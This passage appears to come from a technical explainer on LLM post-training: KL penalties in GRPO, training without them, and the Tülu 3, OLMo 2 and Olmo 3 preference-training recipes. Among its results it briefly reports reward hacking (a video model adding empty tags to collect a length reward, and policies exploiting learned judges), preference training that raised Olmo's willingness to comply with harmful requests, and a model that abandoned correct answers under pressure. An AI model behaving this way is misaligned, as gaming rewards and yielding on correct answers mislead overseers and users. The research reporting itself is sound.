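These results match the theory well. When k1 in the loss did not destabilize training, the Qwen model performed about as well as with no penalty. Liu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's training curves were nearly indistinguishable with k1 in the loss and with no penalty. The harm from the noise evidently depends on the model and the settings.

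Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward produced better models than k3 in the loss. After 250 steps at $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's relative gain in accuracy was 6.21% on two mathematics benchmarks and 19.06% on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's gain was larger in mathematics (15.94%) than in the sciences (3.65%). The correct penalty therefore seems to help, but there is no sign that it helps most on unfamiliar tasks.

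A further test gives better evidence that the gradient is responsible. If the KL estimate is used in both the reward and the loss, the code includes both parts of the gradient, and either k1 or k3 should work. When Shah and colleagues tried this with Qwen at $\beta = 0.1$, using k3 in both places worked better than using it in the loss alone, even though using it in the reward alone had caused collapse.

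The size of the gains is less certain because the comparisons matched $\beta$ rather than KL. The same $\beta$ can restrain the policy by different amounts depending on the penalty, as in the two-option example. Performance fell as $\beta$ rose for both penalties, so k3 in the loss might have performed as well as the other penalty at some $\beta$ below 0.05. Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal KL and saw little difference on similar mathematics problems. Shah and colleagues also measured the entropy of the policies and their forward KL from the reference model, but neither measure explained the gap in performance.

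### Old samples and DeepSeek's correction

All of this assumes that the responses come from the current policy. In practice, GRPO often takes several update steps on one batch, and asynchronous systems generate responses with older weights while training continues. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 then estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL. For example, if the samples came from a policy that gave two options probability 0.5 each, and the current policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, k3 averages 1.267. The reverse KL between these two policies is 0.368, and the forward KL is 0.511.

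Importance sampling weights each sample by the ratio $w = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated it. GRPO weights the reward this way but not the KL penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, May 2025) pointed out the omission and proposed replacing $k_3$ with $w\,k_3$. *DeepSeek-V3.2* adopted the same formula in December 2025.

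The ratio does more than correct for old samples. Even when the samples are fresh and $w$ equals 1, the code differentiates it, and its derivative supplies the missing part of the gradient:

$$\nabla (w\,k_3) = w\,(k_3 + 1 - \delta)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = w \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y)$$

In the two-option example, the part of the gradient GRPO already had is 0.4 and the part the ratio restores is −0.202, which add up to the true gradient of 0.198. The formula also shows that the two parts combine into the log-ratio for every sample, so k3's extra term disappears after differentiation.

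This matters most for tokens to which the policy assigns a much lower probability than the reference model does. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.0001, the original penalty multiplies that token's gradient by −999, and the corrected one (with $w = 1$) by −6.9. According to DeepSeek, these unbounded weights cause noisy updates that degrade the quality of later samples and destabilize training. DeepSeek does not report how much the correction helped on its own. The correction also works token by token, so it doesn't include the effect of a token on later ones. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) stresses that importance weighting can't restore that effect.

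The asynchronous experiments by Shah and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty with an inexact gradient can still be useful. They trained Qwen3-4B on number puzzles at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level means older samples, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. None of the four penalties has the exact gradient in this setting. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with the other two penalties or with no penalty. Of the two stable penalties, k1 in the reward again gave the more accurate Qwen2.5-7B model.

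### Why did the incorrect penalty train strong models?

GRPO with k3 in the loss still worked for DeepSeek-R1 and many later models, most likely because policies usually stay close to the reference model on most tokens, where the gradient error is tiny. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 in the two-option example, the true gradient is 0.0497 and k3 in the loss gives 0.0500. This follows from a general result in Schulman's post that a broad family of divergences, including both KLs, has the same shape near the reference model.

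Computing k3 per token also helps, because the probability ratio of a whole response can be enormous. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in diffusion language models, which refine all parts of a response together instead of writing it from left to right. The paper's method has to treat the response as a single unit. On Sudoku puzzles, rewards stagnated with k3, rose and then collapsed with k1, and increased steadily with k2.

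When the policy moves far from the reference model, k3 in the loss corrects too strongly for tokens that have become much less likely and too weakly for tokens that have become much more likely. If a token has become 100 times as likely as under the reference model, the correct weight on its gradient is 4.6, while k3's is 0.99 and can never exceed 1. Liu and colleagues found that k2 in the loss held the policy closer to the reference model than k3 did at the same $\beta$, though they acknowledge that a milder penalty late in training may sometimes help. For mathematics, the DeepSeek-V3.2 developers found that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results, and errors in the penalty will do little damage where it hardly affects training.

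Putting the KL penalty in the reward, the textbook alternative, can also fail in GRPO. When Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models this way, all three collapsed. They attribute the collapse to GRPO's normalization of rewards within each group. Suppose a group has two sampled answers, both correct, with log-ratios of 1 and 3, and $\beta = 0.001$. Their rewards after the penalty are 0.999 and 0.997, which GRPO normalizes to +1 and −1. A correct and an incorrect answer would also get +1 and −1, so normalization has made a negligible penalty as strong as the reward itself. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by using RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

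Yao and colleagues' own method, FRPO, normalizes the rewards first and then subtracts the log-ratios of the current and later tokens. It therefore has the correct KL gradient on fresh samples, including the effect on later tokens. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, where a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is right:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
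|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 47.5% | 55.6% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 49.5% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| GRPO, penalty in the loss | 50.9% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| FRPO | 52.2% | 66.6% | 72.6% |

FRPO won by a wide margin on the largest model, but the theoretically incomplete penalty in the loss did slightly better on the 4B model, where it also scored nine points higher than using no penalty. The reported error margins come from resampling answers, not from repeating the training, so some of these differences may be due to chance. All three models still improved when trained with the incomplete penalty.

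## Why can reasoning models be trained without a KL penalty?

Developers usually train reasoning models with a program that marks each final answer right or wrong. With this kind of reward, common KL penalties barely restrict the policy that training aims for, so removing them does less harm than the RLHF derivation suggests. A small penalty must act mainly by changing the path that training takes toward that policy. Training on the model's own samples usually works without a penalty. The usual penalties also don't reliably prevent a decline late in training.

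### What the theory loses at β = 0

The formula for the optimal policy divides the reward by $\beta$, so it is undefined when $\beta$ is zero. The objective is then just to maximize the average reward. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that any policy that always answers correctly achieves this maximum. A policy that always gives the same correct solution scores as well as one that gives many different correct solutions.

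A penalty breaks this tie. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the *filtered model*, which is the reference model with its wrong responses removed:

$$p_*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{A(x)} \ \text{ if } y \text{ is correct, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $A(x)$ is the reference model's chance of answering correctly. Of all the policies that are always correct, this one has the lowest KL from the reference model, namely $-\log A(x)$.

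Dymetman's example has five responses with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, of which only the first three are correct. The filtered model assigns those three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and has a KL of 0.69 from the reference. A policy that always gives the first response has a KL of 2.30. The two policies score the same without a penalty, but the filtered model scores higher with any positive $\beta$.

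The tie matters because variety in a model's answers is useful. Dymetman cites several studies in which RLVR raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Coverage sometimes fell below that of the original model.

### How little the usual penalties bind

With a reward of 1 or 0, the optimal policy's log-odds of a correct answer exceed the reference model's by $1/\beta$. The table shows what this allows on a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, and on one that it solves once in a million attempts:

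| $\beta$ | Increase in log-odds | Optimal success rate from 1% | From one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 25 | over 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

DeepSeek-R1 used a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.001, according to *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Keeping a model that starts at 10% accuracy from rising above 90% would take a $\beta$ of about 0.23. GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1. The forward KL, which GRPO's usual penalty resembles, is somewhat stricter, but at $\beta = 0.04$ it still lets accuracy reach 96% on a problem the model initially solves 1% of the time.

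A small KL penalty also does little to preserve variety. Suppose that, in the five-response example, training can't reach the filtered model and must end at one of two other policies. One is 93% correct and spreads its correct answers much as the filtered model does. The other is 98% correct but gives a single response 88% of the time. For any $\beta$ below about 0.064, the RLHF objective is higher for the repetitive policy, because its extra five percentage points of accuracy outweigh the penalty for its higher KL.

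Dymetman argues that real models face this choice, because a language model can easily memorize one solution but often cannot represent the filtered model. In his example, a response has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the first token equals the last, so nine responses are correct. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last. At $\beta = 0.2$, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone.

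He calls this a failure of the objective because the same limited policy could have come much closer to the filtered model. But the closest such policy, measured by forward KL, was correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference model, while the collapse produced a large gain in accuracy.

Even when he removed the limit, so that the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, training that began with a very small $\beta$ still collapsed. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse, so the penalty's effect depended on the path training took as well as the optimum it targeted.

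### The reasons for removing it

The best-known recipe without a KL penalty is *DAPO* (2025), an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move a long way.

Training a model to solve a problem reliably requires a large KL divergence from the reference model only when the reference model almost never produces a solution. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the trained model can solve it every time with a divergence of only $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$ nats. Larger divergences on such problems come from the way training proceeds, and a KL penalty could in principle discourage them without reducing accuracy.

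*DAPO* also does not test the effect of removing the KL penalty. Its changes raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 30 with plain GRPO to 50. The paper reports the score after each of five additions, but removing the penalty is not one of them.

Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-like Training* (2025) that does not divide by the standard deviation, also drops the KL penalty. In Dymetman's summary, both recipes omit it on the grounds that it is too conservative for long reasoning. The DeepSeek-V3.2 developers took the more qualified position that the best penalty strength differs by domain and that mathematics needs little or no penalty.

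Practice in 2026 is mixed. Lambert's textbook reports that many recent recipes omit the KL penalty. Researchers often treat DAPO, which omits it, as the standard baseline. Other methods, such as Yao and colleagues' FRPO, keep a penalty and try to fix it.

### Training with and without the penalty

Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, ran a direct comparison on Qwen3-1.7B. They trained it on mathematics with three rewards: correctness alone, correctness plus a bonus for short answers, and correctness plus their own bonus for answers that depend closely on the question. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

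| Reward | $\beta = 0.001$ | $\beta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 53.37% | 53.97% |
| Correctness and brevity | 52.64% | 52.82% |
| Correctness and dependence on the question | 54.13% | 53.31% |

The differences are under one point and do not all have the same sign. The finite number of test problems alone could produce gaps of this size. The theory also predicts small differences, because a penalty of 0.001 hardly changes the optimum. The result provides little evidence about stronger penalties or runs longer than the 500 steps used here.

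Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects are. They report that training easily collapsed at $\beta = 0$ and that a penalty of $\beta = 0.0001$ fixed this. With a penalty that small, the optimal policy's log-odds of a correct answer would be 10,000 higher than the reference model's, so the penalty can't have helped by constraining the optimal policy.

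One possible mechanism is that GRPO's reward signal vanishes when every response in a group earns the same reward. If a policy stops following the required format, all its responses earn a format reward of zero, and only the KL penalty still favors the old behavior. Common optimizers rescale gradients by their recent size, so even a tiny, steady gradient can move the weights. Liao and colleagues did not test this. Their published evidence is a single pair of curves showing the reward for correct formatting, which could also reflect an unlucky run. They suggest that the need for a penalty may be specific to this kind of task.

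The experiments in the previous section also gave mixed results. A KL penalty in the loss helped one Qwen3 model but hurt a larger one, and it stabilized asynchronous training.

### Why the penalty fails to stop a late decline

If a KL penalty protects a model from overtraining, the benefit should be clearest in long runs. Huang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on AIME 2024 peaked. After that, the reward on training problems kept rising while the AIME score fell. They restarted training from the peak with four penalty weights, using the peak model as the reference.

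Penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A penalty of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. With the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly.

Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the KL. Reverse KL penalizes a policy for producing responses that are unlikely under the reference model, but only weakly penalizes it for no longer producing likely ones. A policy can therefore narrow to a few kinds of response while incurring only a small penalty. Their measurements fit this account. Forward KL rises when a policy stops producing responses that are likely under the reference model. After 100 steps, stronger penalties had greatly reduced the reverse KL but had reduced the forward KL much less.

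This can't be the whole explanation, because their main runs put the k3 estimate in the loss, and its per-token gradient is that of the forward KL, not the reverse. They saw the same pattern with k2, whose per-token gradient is that of the reverse KL. Both penalties are computed only on text that the policy itself writes. Once the policy stops producing a line of reasoning, there are no samples through which either penalty could preserve it, and that may matter more than the choice of estimate.

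Their remedy, ARMOR, supplies those samples by adding one correct response from the reference model to every group. This addition alone was enough to stabilize training. ARMOR also replaces the policy in PPO's probability ratio with a mixture of the policy and the reference model, which raised peak performance. On three sets of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 45.8% with ARMOR, compared with 40.6% at DAPO's best checkpoint, and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 54.3%, compared with 45.6%. They chose checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which biases the results on that benchmark upward, but scores on the other two sets also improved.

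ARMOR also reached higher accuracy when the researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy every 80, 120 or 160 steps than when they kept the reference fixed. They modeled these updates on the training of DeepSeek-R1. Xu and colleagues had earlier improved PPO with a slowly moving reference.

For an ordinary KL penalty, the mathematics of such resets is simple. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every phase multiplies the policy by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $n$ phases

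$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,n\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for a single penalty of weight $\beta/n$, so ten phases at $\beta = 0.1$ end at the same policy as one phase at $\beta = 0.01$. A penalty with regular resets therefore limits how quickly the policy moves, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move given enough resets.

### What the model forgets

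Another reason to use a KL penalty is to preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.76 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 12,000 updates. They compared a penalty with a more direct method, mixing in some of the text from midtraining, a stage of training on curated text that follows pretraining.

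| Training | MATH-500 | MMLU | SciQ | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval+ | Change in loss on held-out midtraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 37.0% | 51.0% | 31.2% | 12.0% | 0 |
| RL, no penalty | 16.8% | 37.1% | 50.2% | 27.9% | 15.2% | +0.074 |
| RL with 0.5% earlier text | 16.8% | 40.0% | 62.0% | 32.3% | 12.0% | −0.087 |
| RL with 5% earlier text | 16.9% | 40.8% | 65.1% | 30.1% | 10.9% | −0.147 |
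| Extra midtraining, then RL | 17.0% | 37.5% | 53.0% | 31.5% | 15.5% | +0.047 |

Training without a KL penalty caused slight forgetting. A typical token of the held-out text became about 7% less likely, and accuracy on the science questions in ARC-Challenge fell by three points. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, held steady, and programming improved.

Song and colleagues then added KL penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 to RL without the extra text. Stronger penalties reduced the rise in held-out loss, but the strongest also substantially lowered accuracy and coverage in mathematics. No penalty matched the overall results of mixing in text, although the weaker ones gave better programming accuracy.

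The strongest penalty hurt performance, which is good evidence that penalties act by changing the path of training. On a problem that the model solves 6.5% of the time, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would be right more than 90% of the time under either direction of the KL. The model trained without a penalty averaged only 17% on MATH-500, so the optimum was far from limiting performance, and the penalty slowed learning long before the model could reach it.

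The comparison is less fair as a test of preventing forgetting, because training on more text can teach the model something new, while a penalty can at best keep it as it was. SciQ and MMLU scores did rise above those of the starting model. But the extra text alone doesn't explain these gains, since both scores were much closer to their starting values when the model trained on the additional corpus before RL instead of during it.

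*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) helps explain why adding a little old data to SFT greatly reduces forgetting. It studies a simplified model with one old behavior and one new one. The optimal weight on the old behavior is zero if SFT uses only new examples, but rises to $\lambda$ if a share $\lambda$ of the examples is old. The paper's account of RL relies on a KL term toward a target that already includes the old behavior, so it can't explain why RL without a penalty forgets so little.

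### What keeps training on course?

Three explanations are common: a program that checks answers is hard to exploit, training a model on its own samples changes it conservatively, and clipping already limits changes to the policy. All three could be true, and no experiment described here separates their effects.

Checking answers with a program removes one of the original reasons for the KL penalty, which was to keep the policy among responses that the reward model can score reliably. *DAPO* adopts rule-based rewards for this reason. When learned judges supply the reward, policies exploit them, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent this in tests by Liu, Yu and colleagues. But long training can still go wrong with a correct checker, as it did in the late decline that Huang and colleagues studied. Policies can also exploit rules that measure something other than correctness. For example,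 the video model of Liao and colleagues learned to add empty tags to its answers to collect a reward for length.

The argument that on-policy updates are conservative starts from the fact that they reinforce responses the model already gives. Song and colleagues used MaxRL, in which each update fits the current policy's own correct responses. The target is the current policy with its wrong answers removed, which is the closest always-correct policy to the current one in KL. If the first update hit this target exactly, it would produce the starting model with its wrong answers removed, which is also the policy that an infinitely small KL penalty selects.

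Real updates can favor correct responses that are already more common. Suppose two correct responses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the wrong ones share the remaining 0.5, and each response has its own adjustable score. An ordinary policy-gradient step raises the first response's score four times as much as the second's (0.20 against 0.05), so the first becomes even more likely relative to the second. Nothing at $\beta = 0$ reverses this, which may be one source of the loss of variety.

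This loss is not inevitable. In the run by Song and colleagues without a penalty or extra text, the share of MATH-500 problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. That run, which showed modest forgetting after 12,000 updates, is the best support here that on-policy learning by itself causes little drift, but it used one small model and had no matching SFT run on the same problems. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) aims to compare the two methods' effects inside the network, but it starts RL from the SFT model, so it tests RL after SFT rather than in place of it.

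Clipping is the weakest explanation. It limits how far a token's probability moves from its value at the start of each batch, but not how far it moves from its value in the reference model over many batches. With DAPO's upper limit of 28%, a token could go from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches without crossing the limit. *DAPO* had raised that limit from 20% to preserve variety, and the AIME score rose from 36 to 38. The runs by Song and colleagues used no PPO-style clipping, and their samples came from slightly outdated versions of the model, yet the model kept most of its abilities without a KL penalty. However, MaxRL gives wrong answers zero weight in those runs, so the training never directly lowered a response's probability. GRPO does, so clipping may matter more there.

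## What do open training recipes rely on that the theory does not explain?

Open training recipes rely on settings that developers found by trial and error and on data they chose for its effect on benchmarks. The derivations include $\beta$ but don't determine its value, and they don't cover learning rates, data mixes or which checkpoint to keep. They also give little reason to expect a model to improve by training on pairs in which both responses are worse than its own. Experiments show that this can work, but pairs built on the same idea also made one model much more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure.

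### Why open recipes are useful evidence

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released three families of models that use SFT, then DPO, then RLVR: Tülu 3 (2024), OLMo 2 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025). Unlike many developers, it published the training data along with the weights. It also published the code and intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers can change one stage, run it again and compare the result with the official model.

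*How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (Ai2, 2026) reports that preference training made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced part of the increase to individual preference pairs in which the chosen response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it.

The records are still incomplete. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran OLMo 2's training, notes that the logs of its RLVR runs are not public. The run names include learning rates of $7 \times 10^{-7}$ and $9 \times 10^{-7}$, but the published commands use $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

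### Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) starts from Llama 3.1 base models. It builds preference pairs by collecting four responses to each prompt from a pool of models and having GPT-4o rate each response for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average rating becomes the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response becomes the rejected one. The 8B model trained on 271,409 pairs. Only 7% of these belong to the subset labeled on-policy, in which one response came from the SFT model.

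These are the average benchmark scores after each stage (the 405B model's average covers slightly different tests):

| Stage | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.1 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| DPO | 64.4 | 75.9 | 79.6 |
| RLVR | 64.8 | 76.0 | 80.7 |

DPO contributed most of the improvement after SFT, though it also lowered the 8B model's safety score from 93.1 to 87.2.

The developers chose the DPO settings in the same early trials that compared DPO with PPO. Only length-normalized DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the response's length, beat the starting score of 55.7, and its six runs show a pattern:

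| $\beta$ | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 53.4 |
| 10 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
| 15 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.7 |
| 5 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 | 57.3 |

A larger $\beta$, a lower learning rate and fewer epochs each helped, and all three limit how far training moves the model. In these runs, $\beta$ seems to have helped mainly by reducing overtraining. The final value of 5 is less extreme than it looks because dividing by length makes it equivalent to 0.01 in ordinary DPO for a 500-token response.

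The best learning rate depended on the data. In trials with the 70B model, the developers compared an earlier mix of preference data with the mix they eventually adopted:

| Learning rate | Earlier mix | Final mix |
|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 71.17 | 74.35 |

Anyone who had compared the mixes only at the higher learning rate would have chosen the wrong one.

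Several experiments with the preference data gave results that would have been hard to predict. Preference pairs aimed at mathematics and code did not improve performance in either. For another set, a program confirmed that each chosen response obeyed the constraints in its prompt, such as a required format. These verified pairs raised the score on IFEval, which tests this skill, by only one point and slightly lowered the overall average. New prompts helped, but 383,000 pairs made from the same prompts worked no better than 64,000. The choice of judge made little difference, with average scores ranging only from 56.6 to 57.3 across labels from five models.

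Many of these differences are small. The 14 published trials of data mixes span less than two points. Retraining the 8B SFT model with five random seeds changed its average by 0.3 points, so the larger differences between mixes are probably real. At 70B, however, three SFT seeds differed by up to 2.6 points. The report includes no seed comparison for the DPO stage.

The RLVR stage used PPO and rewarded the model for correct math answers and for following constraints. For the 8B model, the developers tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one that did best on MATH and IFEval. Some runs reached 89.4% on grade-school math, compared with 87.6% for the released model, but they usually did worse on other benchmarks. The released scores therefore depend partly on which checkpoint the developers chose.

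Making so many choices by benchmark score risks overfitting to the benchmarks, so Lambert and colleagues held out other tests during development. DPO raised the 8B model's average score by 3.4 points on a sample of the development tests and by 2.0 points on the held-out tests. Most of the gain seems to generalize, but not for every skill. On BigCodeBench, a held-out programming test, the score fell from 11.5 after SFT to 9.5 after DPO and 7.4 after RLVR.

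OLMo 2 came out a month after Tülu 3. Nathan Lambert, who worked on both, says in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that the team simply applied the Tülu 3 recipe. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the team built new preference data for OLMo 2, including 378,301 pairs for the 1B model.

### Learning from two weak responses

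The Tülu 3 recipe takes its chosen responses from strong models, which can write better responses than the model being trained. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the chosen responses don't have to be better. They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses (the delta), even if both are worse than its own. If so, preference training on such pairs would improve the model beyond the quality of the chosen responses, while SFT on the chosen responses would not help.

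The first test of this used an easily counted feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response before training.

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings against 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model's outputs toward the examples, while DPO moved them far past the examples. Learning from the difference between two responses can therefore also produce very bad outputs. For instance, the model trained to prefer three headings to two made nearly every word a heading.

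A second experiment, on general quality, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model from the same family. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but it came from training on chosen responses that were no better than what the model could already write.

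Geng and colleagues then replaced Tülu 3's preference data but kept its prompts and the 8B SFT model, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. They generated the new responses with two models no larger than 3B and used no judge. The larger model wrote every chosen response, and the smaller wrote every rejected one.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's own average | 8B model after DPO |
|---|---|---|
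| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best of these sets matched the original data, which had cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o ratings alone. However, Qwen 2.5 3B was much better than the 8B model at some tasks, which the averages do not show. On MATH, Qwen scored 63.1 and the 8B model 31.2, so the 8B model's rise to 42.6 after DPO could reflect ordinary learning from a better teacher. That explanation fits the gain in instruction following less well, because the 8B model already scored higher than Qwen on IFEval, 71.3 to 64.0, and rose to 78.6 after training.

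Across 21 pairings of Qwen models from 0.5B to 72B, results improved as the difference in quality between the two responses grew, up to a difference of about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Beyond that, neither a larger difference nor a higher-quality chosen response helped much. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, did harm. Both responses in these pairs were much better than the 8B model's own, and both lost probability during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behavior, which would be a harmful case of displacement.

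### What the theory offers

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the effect for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on its angle to the true direction. Training a student to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's moves it along

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the better and worse teachers. This difference always has a positive component along the true direction, however poor both teachers are. It also contains their errors, but in a space with many dimensions those errors are unlikely to line up with the student's. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs that are 70% and 60% accurate can improve a student that is already 80% accurate.

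The theorem guarantees that the student can improve, but the improvement may be small. If the errors of all three models are at right angles, the student in this example can reach only 80.2%, and training for too long leaves it worse than it was at the start. If the two teachers make errors in the same direction, most of the error cancels in the subtraction and the student can reach 87.4%. This may be one reason pairing two models from the same family works well, though the experiments did not test it.

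The result is odd if DPO's reward measures quality as judges see it. That interpretation only explains how the responses in the data compare, so it gives no reason for a policy to become better than the best of them. It also makes accurate labels seem essential. Yet Geng and colleagues found that labeling pairs by model size alone worked as well as labeling the same pairs with GPT-4o (63.4 and 62.9), although the two sets of labels disagreed on about a fifth of the pairs.

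It makes more sense if the reward measures which model probably wrote a response. Suppose that model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one. Given two responses, the log-odds that $C$ wrote the first and $R$ the second, instead of the reverse, are

$$\log \frac{p_C(y_1 \mid x)}{p_R(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_C(y_2 \mid x)}{p_R(y_2 \mid x)}$$

This is exactly a Bradley–Terry model in which a response's score is $\log(p_C/p_R)$. Substituting that score into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives

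$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The ideal policy is therefore the student adjusted by the ratio between its teachers, rather than a copy of the better teacher. Suppose 10% of the student's responses have some feature, compared with 6% of $C$'s and 2% of $R$'s, and responses differ in nothing else. At $\beta = 1$, the student's share rises to 26%, whereas imitating $C$ would lower it to 6%. In Interconnects, Finbarr Timbers, another Olmo 3 developer, compares delta learning to guidance in image generators, which also amplifies the difference between two predictions.

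This reading explains the direction of the change better than its size. The formula doesn't cover responses that neither teacher would write, such as one with 81 headings. It also doesn't predict that pairing two strong models would do harm.

### How Olmo 3 used delta learning

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used delta learning in the DPO stage for both their reasoning model, Think, and their chat model, Instruct. They report that Think improved at every stage, and that the contrastive pairs extended its reasoning beyond what SFT alone could provide and prepared it for reinforcement learning. Think's SFT data already came largely from strong Qwen and DeepSeek models, according to Lambert, so more imitation may have had little to add.

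The preference data for Instruct consist of 125,000 delta pairs, in which Qwen3-32B's response is preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's; 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 models; and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. *WildTrace* (2026) reran the DPO stage of the 7B model with one epoch, $\beta = 5$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Ettinger and colleagues again relied on trial and error, running each stage several times with different learning rates and other settings.

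*GroupDPO* (2026) shows how much such settings can matter for this model. It trained the 7B SFT model with a DPO variant that compares groups of eight responses, with and without an added SFT term. These are its scores on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems:

| SFT term | $\beta$ | Earlier checkpoint | After 1,139 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 74.2 (step 200) | 0.0 |
| Yes | 2 | 87.4 (step 500) | 85.8 |
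| Yes | 5 | 87.2 (step 600) | 85.8 |
| Yes | 10 | 87.4 (step 600) | 86.6 |
| Yes | 15 | 86.6 (step 1,100) | 87.2 |

Without the SFT term, the model lost all measured mathematical ability by the end of training. With the term, changing $\beta$ or the checkpoint had little effect on this measure but a larger effect on AIME 2024 problems, where the score at $\beta = 5$ fell from 33.3 to 24.2 between the two checkpoints.

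### A side effect that nobody put in the data

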